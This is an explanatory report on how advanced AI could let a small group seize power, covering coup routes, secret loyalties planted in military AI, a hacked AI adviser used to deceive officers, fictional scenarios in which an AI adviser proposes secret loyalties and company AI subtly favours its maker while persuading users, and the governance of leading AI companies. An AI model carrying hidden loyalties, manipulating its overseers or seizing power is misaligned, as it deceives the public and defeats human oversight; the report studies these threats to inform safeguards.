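The last risk factor is a few people having much stronger AI than anyone else. Opposition parties, courts, rival companies and security services can normally hire experts as good as their opponents'. They would lose this ability if the best strategists, hackers and weapons designers were all copies of a model they could not use.

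For this to happen, one AI project has to get far ahead of the others and stay there. Forethought gives three reasons this might happen. Training costs are rising beyond what most organisations can pay, AI that improves itself could turn a short lead into a long one, and a government might merge the leading projects for national security. Access to the best models could also narrow within a project. Executives could demand versions without safeguards, and the researchers who now need those models for their work could be replaced by them.

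The lead would also have to be in skills that help someone seize power. Davidson told AXRP that he expected strategic planning to improve later than coding and mathematics, because there is no quick automatic way to score a political plan. A company's AI could therefore be far ahead in programming and still give the chief executive mediocre advice on how to outmanoeuvre a parliament.

Restricted access already exists in a milder form. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because it was very good at finding flaws in software, and gave selected partners access so that they could repair their systems first. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that one company decided who could use the model to defend their systems.

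### From AI to a seizure of power

Forethought describes four ways to take power with military AI. Three of them are possible only after the state's forces have replaced many soldiers with autonomous systems.

| Route | What the plotter does | What must already be true |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Gives the order openly | Military AI puts one person's orders above the law |
| Secret loyalty | Activates a loyalty that the army doesn't know about | Compromised AI designed or controls the army's systems |
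| Hacking | Takes over some systems and disables others | The plotter is far ahead in hacking, and many systems share the same flaws |
| Secret build-up | Builds a private robot force | AI can do the research and run the factories without human workers |

Hacking is the route to a coup on which AI has made the most visible progress, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But breaking into a company's servers is much easier than seizing many separate weapons systems at once and holding them while their owners fight back.

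The report illustrates the secret build-up with a fictional chief executive whose company automates its own research and then replaces all its employees. The company makes a fortune and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, he orders the robots to make tiny drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital. The story depends on the government letting one company acquire this much industry before it acts. Factories need land, power and raw materials, so they would be harder to hide than software.

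Another character, Dr Nathan Reeves, runs a US government project to build superintelligence, and his story combines all three risk factors. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation is advanced enough to detect this. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has the army's robots surround the White House. Until then, he has mostly been trying to prevent what he sees as a misuse of power, which is a more believable motive than a plan to become dictator.

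AI could also help with a coup that uses human soldiers. In one scenario, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officials hack it and use it to tell all of these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. On Singh's theory, this could work better than broadcasting from a captured radio station, because each officer would hear the message privately from a source he already trusted.

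An elected leader may be able to stage a coup without soldiers by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters and removing the limits on his power one by one. Political scientists call this an executive coup. Davidson considers Venezuela the clearest complete example and Hungary a recent move in that direction. The process has usually been slow and uncertain, because opponents fight back and the leader needs many people to carry out his policies. Venezuela's future ruler, for example, was in prison at one point.

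AI could help a leader who already holds office take more power. Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could investigate every opponent for minor offences and leave its friends alone. It could also use AI to replace the officials who are meant to restrain it, such as those who run elections. Each step might be legal, and there might be no single moment when soldiers or citizens could recognise a coup and refuse to go along.

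### What present use of AI shows

When Forethought published the report, military AI did only what its operators told it to, and the operators were responsible for keeping within the law. The systems were neither autonomous nor common enough for someone to stage a coup by hacking them. So armies already treat obedience as the normal design, and changing that would take a deliberate decision. But a human operator could still refuse an order, so we can't infer from these systems whom a robot army would obey if a president and a court gave it opposite orders.

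AI may take over civilian government work sooner. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half of the country's officials. Neither government has shown that it can do this.

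Officials can resist being monitored by AI, as they did in China. A system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019, local governments began to withdraw it under pressure from the officials it monitored, who had this leverage because the state still needed them.

### The safeguards and their weaknesses

Forethought believes that safeguards could make the risk very low if work on them began immediately. It first proposes rules that would require AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties or get around security, and would bar government AI from serving a political party. Companies could train their models to follow these rules and write the rules into contracts with governments.

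Coups often begin in legal grey areas, so an AI system might not know which side is right when a president and a legislature each accuse the other of breaking the constitution. If a committee or court made the final decision, its members could use that power to stage a coup themselves. AI could instead try to predict what judges would decide if they were acting in good faith, but someone would have to define good faith.

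Strict obedience to the law also has a drawback. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson agreed that this was a serious problem. Today nobody knows what an army would do if California tried to secede. Once the army consists of machines, their design will determine what it does, even if the designers never considered secession.

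The report also proposes that no single person should command enough robots to stage a coup. Human officers could each control a small group, or large groups could act only when several people approved. Either safeguard would give people back some of the ability to refuse that Singh's theory depends on. It would also slow an army down, so the pressure to relax it would be greatest in wartime, when a leader can most easily argue for exceptions. Simple remote off-switches could help in an emergency, as long as the plotter didn't control them.

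Independent audits are the main protection against secret loyalties. Forethought wants auditors to have access to a model's internals, its training data and the code behind it, and later experiments are consistent with that recommendation. But a company may refuse access, and its AI may be much more capable than the auditors' own. If the auditors use the company's AI for the audit, it may share the loyalty they are looking for.

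Companies can also make secret loyalties harder to plant by dividing development between teams and having several people review all the code. A digital fingerprint taken right after training would show whether anyone had altered the model later, but not whether it already had a secret loyalty. The most dangerous insider is the chief executive, who can usually change the company's security rules.

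Wider access to powerful AI would help others keep up with a would-be ruler, but it could also help terrorists and hostile states. Forethought therefore recommends sharing some abilities more widely than others. AI that is good at strategy should usually be public, while hacking tools should go first to the people who protect important systems. Access to military AI should be the most limited, because it is the most useful for taking power by force, and several government bodies should oversee it.

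Finally, armies should buy from several suppliers. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while a competitor's AI had the power to shut it down. A plotter would then have to compromise both. But buying from several manufacturers offers little protection if they all use the same company's AI to design their products. And if a head of state openly demanded robots that obeyed him, every supplier could build them.

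Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so it is worth preventing one. Other powerful people would also have reason to defend a rule that protected them. This reasoning is plausible for someone like Reeves, who drifts into his plot, but less reassuring about a president who has already defeated the courts.

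### Objections

If several companies have AI of similar quality, they and the government can watch one another. This is a strong objection to any scenario where one person has an overwhelming lead. It also makes it riskier to give an AI secret loyalties, since rivals could test each other's models. But it does little about openly loyal machines that the government controls, because citizens with excellent AI of their own still couldn't install it in the army's robots.

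Armies are cautious buyers and may also automate too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Davidson points out that an automated army would contain hundreds of different systems, and that human contractors or simpler AI might notice an attempt to build a hidden loyalty into all of them. He thinks this could defeat a company's coup altogether. Forethought replies that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, and that a war could force armies to automate faster. Slow automation would protect against coups that need robots, but not against an elected leader who uses AI to wear down his opponents.

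A plotter also has to trust his AI models. Filan suggested that anyone who built a model with a secret loyalty should worry that it was also secretly loyal to goals of its own. Davidson replied that a company might have good evidence that its model was aligned, and that companies are likely to release their models widely anyway. If the plotter's trust was misplaced, the models might take power from him after the coup, so one person's attempt to seize control could end with humanity losing it to AI.

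The fear of a coup could also help someone carry one out. A president who wanted the strongest AI for himself could take over the leading companies and say that he was preventing their owners from seizing power. He might even believe this, and a company that resisted would seem to prove him right. Yet Forethought warns that a single national project would leave the army with one AI supplier, and no one outside the project with the skill to check its systems for secret loyalties.

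Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed national project could be safer than the current situation, because companies now face so few constraints. He would still prefer several competing projects under regulation. The government could then inspect the companies, but it wouldn't own the only AI that could be used to check on it.

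## Who the small group would be, and how likely its rule is

The head of a government and the head of an AI company could each try to take power with AI, but the head of a government would start with far greater advantages. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates the odds of the main ways a very small group could come to control humanity's future. nonplus is the author's pseudonym on the online forum LessWrong, and Forethought's newsletter carried the same post. nonplus puts the overall chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 23%. Most of that risk involves a head of government, while routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%.

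### What the 23% means

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, by which nonplus means that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who saw a 50% chance of both happening together would therefore put the risk at about 11.5%, plus whatever chance they saw of a small group taking control in other circumstances.

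If AI systems are aligned to obey whoever controls them, even against the law, the systems would not take over, but a few people could more easily use them to rule.

Because of its limit of 25 people, the estimate wouldn't count a world run by several hundred executives, generals and officials, even if everyone else had no say. It also wouldn't count a dictator who controlled only one country. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. Someone who had just seized power in a coup could still be far from controlling the future.

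nonplus arrives at the figure by combining gut estimates with a simple model, which itself runs on gut estimates about narrower questions. The ranges are wide, and a small example shows how sensitive estimates like these can be. Suppose a route to power has four steps that must all succeed. If each step has a 50% chance, the route has a 6% chance. If each has a 70% chance, the route has a 24% chance. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the chance that the courts fail to stop a president, for instance, is 50% or 70%.

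Breaking the problem into parts lets people who disagree about the total find out where they disagree, though it doesn't supply the missing evidence. The ranking of the routes may also be more reliable than the total, because some errors affect every route. For example, if nonplus has overestimated how far AI will outperform human soldiers and officials, all the figures are probably too high.

The table lists the two largest routes and the company-led ones. The obstacle for company leaders comes from nonplus, and the other two obstacles come from the wider evidence on autocracies and democracies.

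| Route | Who would rule | Main obstacle | nonplus's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | Most likely the leaders it already has | Autocrats often prefer loyal subordinates to capable ones, and most leading AI companies are in a democracy | One of the two largest routes |
| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company | The head of government, the company's leaders or both | Courts, legislatures, and officials and soldiers who can refuse | One of the two largest routes |
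| The head of an AI company takes power | The company's leader and a few allies | The company's own government can see the danger and has the means to stop it | About 8% for all such routes together |
| All routes | Fewer than 25 people | | About 23% |

### Why a government has the advantage

*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* follows the sociologist Michael Mann in dividing power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can convert one kind into another, but less easily than one might expect. A powerful FBI official, for example, may have no way to become very rich or famous. An AI company has money and some influence over what people read and believe. A president already has an army and legal authority, which usually decide a direct confrontation, while a company would have to acquire them in full view of the people who hold them.

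Governments are also much bigger than companies. According to Hadshar, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. She considers whether a country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI could "outgrow the world" by expanding faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. If the leader doubled in size each year relative to the rest of the world, it would take roughly eight years to go from a quarter of the world's output to 99%, and just over 13 years if it started from 1%.

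The company gets there only about five years later, so its small size wouldn't protect anyone if it could keep growing at that rate. But it would need more than six years to reach half of the world's output, and its government could tax it, break it up or take it over at any time before then. So nonplus's low figure for company leaders depends on governments noticing the growth and acting early.

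Dean Ball's essay *These Parchment Barriers* gives another reason to worry about governments. Ball runs an OpenAI team that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, though he wrote the essay in his own name. He argues that if machines and data centres replaced the soldiers, officials and taxpayers that states have always relied on, a state could keep its power without bargaining with its people. Whoever held office at the time would be well placed to benefit.

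Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CBS he had a similar fear, that one government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could" (quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). He would prefer several elected governments to oversee AI jointly, which he thought would take years to arrange.

Ball and Amodei both work for companies that a government might want to control, so they have a reason to stress this danger. But the argument doesn't depend on their being impartial, because governments have police and armies, and a company that wanted to rule would have to deal with them.

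### What this means for a technical elite

If nonplus is right, the rulers would more often be politicians than engineers. That counts against the idea that the people who understand AI will rule because they understand it. It doesn't contradict Kaczynski, who wrote only of "a tiny elite".

In the world nonplus assumes, superintelligence could do the technical work and would do what the people controlling it intended, so a ruler would need control of the systems more than knowledge of how they work. Most AI researchers would lose their influence if their companies replaced them with AI loyal to a few people at the top, which Hadshar thinks is possible. The "technical elite" would then be only a handful of executives, not all of whom would have technical skills.

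Those executives could still be very important as partners of a head of government. nonplus thinks company leaders are unlikely to succeed because their government would stop them, but that reason doesn't apply when the government is on their side. The 8% is therefore a poor measure of how much companies contribute to the danger.

It is also hard to predict which partner would end up with more power. At first, a president would need the company's models. If the government learned to run and improve them itself, it could do without the company. If only the company could update them, the president would depend on people who could change how his police and army behaved.

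### The evidence on autocracies and democracies

An autocracy would need the fewest political changes, because a small group already rules it. Hadshar notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But the rulers of such a country would have to get ahead of the democracies in AI and then extend their control to everybody else.

Autocrats' habit of choosing loyal subordinates over capable ones would make this harder. They could use AI to watch those subordinates more closely as well as to replace them, as Seva Gunitsky explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* Software could notice when a local official's spending or meetings change. Informants can notice this too, but they have their own interests.

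Both remedies require an autocracy to have good AI already, so they would do more to help it stay ahead than to help it catch up. Closer monitoring can also fail for political reasons, as it did when Chinese officials got the Zero Trust system withdrawn. However, an autocracy could lead in AI without running everything well. It could protect a few research groups from the general incompetence, pay them generously and leave them alone. The loyalty problem therefore makes it harder for an autocracy to win the race for AI, but doesn't rule it out.

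The record of rich democracies is more encouraging. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's finding that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen. Argentina's income then was about $14,000 per person in today's money, and the United States is far above that. According to the post, Turkey now casts some doubt on the rule, but the general trend holds. On that record alone, the chance that an American president would end democracy with the help of an AI company looks small.

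The same post explains why the historical record may stop being a good guide. A government's legitimacy, officials who can block a decision, and soldiers' professional standards restrain a would-be ruler only while he needs many people to cooperate. He will still need them in the next few years, so the record should count for a lot over that period. It should count for much less in judging nonplus's estimate, which assumes superintelligence that could do the work of most of those people. How much less depends on whether governments have put machines in those jobs by then.

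### Rule by a few without a coup

A few people could also come to rule while every institution stays in place. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies, and those systems favour candidates who approve of the companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and they accept this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides the country's foreign policy and investments and shapes what people believe.

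This is close to gradual disempowerment, except that a few people clearly remain in charge. Hadshar thinks AI could keep them in charge by making it much easier to turn money into work. A billionaire today can't expand an organisation without limit, because people have particular skills, refuse some jobs and become harder to coordinate as their numbers grow. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Someone with enough computing power could instead copy AI workers and spend the money they made on more computing power. Hadshar accepts that a shortage of computing power would slow this down, but she still expects it to be much faster than hiring people.

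The public could vote against all this, so the danger also depends on whether people understand in time what is happening. Technology might change too fast for them to follow, or powerful people might deliberately confuse them. Hadshar's profile illustrates this with a fictional company called Apex AI, which automates its own research in 2029. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

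The president later tries to stop Apex from merging with its rival, Paradox AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the proposal fails. Apex's systems have been favouring Apex all along, too subtly for weaker AI to detect. People who ask their own AI advisers about the merger get persuasive arguments for it, because Apex or Paradox made those advisers too. By 2035 the executives could take over the council by force, but they don't need to.

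The story directly challenges nonplus's low figure for company leaders. nonplus expects a government to notice a company becoming too powerful, but the government in the story sees mostly what Apex's systems show it. The scenario works only if the government takes its advice from the company it is supposed to be watching, and if no official, journalist or foreign government with other sources can raise the alarm effectively. One competent, independent source of advice might be enough to prevent this. The government also takes the first step by merging the country's AI projects, so it is hard to say whether this is a company's route to power or a government's.

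Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that much of this is familiar, since big companies already influence politics and factory owners grew powerful during the Industrial Revolution. She also said that today's AI hasn't changed the distribution of power very much. Hadshar agreed that she was predicting something far more extreme than anything in the past, and said she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving now. Her argument depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work, and on a small group having much better access to it than everyone else. According to Qureshi's summary, Hadshar also doubts that checks and balances, which developed over centuries at human speed, will still work at the speed of AI.

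Hadshar's profile also lists developments that would spread power out. More companies might learn to build the best models, or the loop in which AI improves AI might stall and let laggards catch up. Competition might give ordinary people AI nearly as good as anyone's. She adds that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most of today's powerful people, who could lose out to rivals. That is a strong reason to expect resistance, as long as those people recognise the danger before they depend on the systems that threaten them.

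Some of Hadshar's milder outcomes would fall outside nonplus's 23%. In one, a fairly broad set of organisations makes the important decisions, and elections have little effect. More than 25 people would share control, but most citizens would have lost theirs. The chance that some elite takes control from the public must therefore be higher than the chance that fewer than 25 people do.

People might be well off under such an elite, but Hadshar takes seriously the possibility that many would starve once nobody paid them wages. She points out that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, even though preventing it would cost them fairly little.

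### How experts compare concentrated power with other dangers

nonplus's figures are one person's judgment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected the judgments of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and asked about harm over the following five years.

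The experts put the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks if governments and organisations carried on as they were. The other four were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. Even if people took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts gave the centralisation of power a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Only four other risks exceeded 10%.

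The experts' answers don't show that they feared human rulers more than uncontrolled machines. The risk of AI systems pursuing unintended goals did not make the top five, but dangerous capabilities did, and that category overlaps with loss of control. It covers abilities such as deception, political strategy and self-copying, whether a criminal misuses them or a misaligned system uses them on its own. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and, if nothing changed, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures don't separate concern about misuse from concern about AI acting on its own. The experts also answered more than six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an event that might have changed some of their minds.

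The study also defines catastrophe much more broadly than permanent rule by a few people. More than a million deaths would count, as would losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, counts at the same level, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might belong with a death toll above 100 million. An expert who gave the centralisation of power a 10% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of something much less extreme than 25 people ruling the world. The 10% neither confirms nor contradicts nonplus's 23%, which covers the whole century and assumes both superintelligence and alignment.

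The experts thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to the 24 risks overall. They gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. For the centralisation of power, this means the public depends on heads of government and AI companies, the people nonplus thinks most likely to end up in the small group, to limit their own power.

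## Who controls the leading AI companies today

A company head who wanted to take power with AI, alone or alongside a president, would first need firm control of the company. At four of the five leading American AI companies, between one and seven people can outvote all the other shareholders on most matters. At the fifth, OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board. In November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days.

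The table shows who holds formal power at each company. OpenAI's shareholdings date from October 2025, and Anthropic's voting arrangements take effect when it lists on the stock market.

| Company | Votes | Board | Body that can block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27% of shares, the OpenAI Foundation about 26%, employees and other investors the rest | The foundation appoints and removes every director | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release |
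| Anthropic | Seven co-founders jointly direct 50.1% on general matters | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' share can decide all the other seats | None, though the trust can replace the directors it elects |
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, a little over half | Page and Brin, if they vote together | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | Zuckerberg | None |
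| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX | Musk | None |

The last column covers only the companies' own rules, since courts and regulators can stop any of these companies. Page, Brin and Zuckerberg own shares that carry ten votes each, while the shares most people buy carry one vote or none. According to Meta's 2025 filings, Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes but owns roughly 13% of the company.

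Many technology founders set up similar share structures. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's structure is unusual because the founders share control with one another and with a trust that has no financial stake.

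### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's founders have a majority of the votes on most shareholder decisions but do not choose most of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for a listing planned for November. A company that the founders own holds a single new share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share, which elects and removes a majority of the directors. The founders' share carries no vote on those seats, so news reports that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes are wrong about most of the board.

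The seven founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. Each has one vote on how to use the special share, so any four can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If there is no majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

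The founders can keep this power while owning very little of Anthropic. By Lichtenberg's figures, 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The seven founders have roughly 240 million each, so together they own about a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and each would keep a say over the special share even after giving away 98%. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, their ordinary shares also give each of them 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven agreed, they would command about 61% of the vote, including the special share.

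The trust is the main check on them. Four of its five seats are filled. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They choose their own successors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei itself and would have to elect directors willing to do so. It also doesn't set strategy or manage the company day to day. A trustee who objected to a model's release could advise against it and, if that failed, try to change the board.

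The trust has not always used all of its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that shortly before the listing, the board had seven seats. The trust was entitled to fill four of them, but one of those four was vacant. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it can restrain the founders only as long as the employees don't side with them. The employees will get their own class of shares, with votes only on limited matters. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders can't fully check how the trust would fare in a serious conflict.

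KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* predicts that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust will run the company once enough founders have left, but says the trust's members seem better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. It also says that directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' share disappears. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, but they also slow down anyone with a good reason to replace the board.

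Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. A person harmed by Anthropic's AI could sue over the harm but couldn't use the duty to change how the company is run.

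### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

Events at OpenAI have already tested whether directors bound by a mission can overrule a popular chief executive. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it added a business that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board kept control. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat. On paper, a majority of the six directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could stop them.

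On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed Altman in a video call. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people who did not work there: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news moments before the public did. Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed.

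On Saturday, investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that sale was now in doubt.

On Sunday Altman returned to the office as a visitor to negotiate. The talks failed, and late that night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Soon after, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. According to press reports, OpenAI's directors also asked Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined.

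By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm's review found that the directors had acted within their authority but that his conduct had not required removal.

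OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but that right was of little use once most of the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, was ready to hire them. The directors could have ended up in full control of an organisation with few researchers and uncertain funding. In Chin and colleagues' terms, they could set a goal but lacked the capacity to deal with obstacles.

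The directors also weakened their position by not explaining their decision. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, which had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the directors had published a detailed case on the Friday, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter. The letter doesn't show how far the signatories acted out of loyalty, anger at an unexplained decision or concern for the value of their shares. The episode is therefore good evidence that formal power can fail when staff and investors act together against it, but weaker evidence that it always will.

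The employees had leverage because OpenAI could not replace them, just as soldiers and police have leverage over governments in Arendt's account. They used it to restore a chief executive whom the board was supposed to restrain. If AI takes over most of the research, a chief executive will have less to fear from a staff revolt and can no longer count on one to save him. The outcome of a dispute with the board could then depend on which side the company's AI systems obey.

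### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that its non-profit would no longer control. Former employees and outside experts objected. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan, because they supervise charities in their states. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would keep control.

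OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk rules would allow it.

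None of the other four companies has a body with that power over a particular model. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. If the committee blocked a product that staff, customers and investors wanted, it could face the same pressure as the directors did in 2023. It would have firmer legal ground than they had, though, because the attorneys general accepted its authority in writing. Voters elect both attorneys general, which gives the public a small, indirect influence over OpenAI that it doesn't have over Anthropic's trust.

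Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. A listing would add public shareholders to the people who put pressure on OpenAI's directors.

### Computing power, customers and money

An AI company also depends on whoever supplies its computing power. Anthropic gets computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three companies that control most of the world's AI computing capacity. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. It also got access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at about $800 billion.

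Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares without ordinary voting rights, so neither can outvote the founders. But either could delay deliveries of computing capacity, raise prices when a contract ended or favour its own models. Google and SpaceX, another supplier, have a particular reason to do so because they compete directly with Anthropic. Anthropic has some protection because it could move work between its suppliers. The suppliers also want its business. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity.

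Few other organisations could afford to compete. Mother Jones (2026) put the combined capital spending of eight large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025, though the total includes Apple and Tesla, so not all of it went on AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia also spent $11 million on lobbying in 2025, more than ten times as much as in 2023. The technology industry had by then become the second-largest lobby in Washington, after the drug industry.

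Business spending on language models is also concentrated in a few companies. In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of it, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the ranking, but that interest is less likely to have affected its estimate of the three companies' combined share, 88%.

Large customers have some influence over AI companies. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, five customers provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them threatened to leave, that would influence Anthropic far more than a complaint from an ordinary subscriber.

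### How secure the leaders are

The leading companies change places often. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI had half of the business market in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%, but two years later Anthropic was ahead. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic then struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% that quarter, which he considered disappointing.

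This competition makes it harder for any one company to get far enough ahead to dictate terms to the others. It does less to give people outside these companies a say, because a customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic moves influence from one small group of executives to another.

Open-weight models spread power further, because once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't take back the copies or change how they behave. Nearly all the big Chinese AI companies publish their models' parameters. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A year earlier, it had estimated the gap at about a year.

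Scores from September 2026 suggest that Chinese companies have not matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Wheatley (2026) writes that they have in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. In *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave that closed Anthropic model 58 on its index of general ability. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the same index for its best open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

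A model that is a few months old would be good enough for most businesses. But Menlo estimated that open-weight models' share of business use fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, so few customers have left the big companies even though they could. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, which many users would have to rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

A short lag could also become much more serious if AI automated AI research. At the speed Christiano expects, a developer three months behind could be missing several years' worth of progress by today's standards. It would lose its main way of catching up if the leader stopped releasing its best models and used them only for its own research. Open-weight models are therefore good protection against a company that overcharges or restricts its customers today, but it is doubtful that they would protect against one whose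 research was rapidly increasing its lead.

### Whether a few companies already decide for everyone

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that fear of future machines distracts from the power AI companies already have. He says people such as Altman and Musk warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology that might cause it. In his view, the warnings cast them as humanity's reluctant guardians, which helps justify huge investment, little regulation and leaving decisions to a few people. Meanwhile, he argues, politicians neglect people whom automated systems already harm, such as Amazon warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance.

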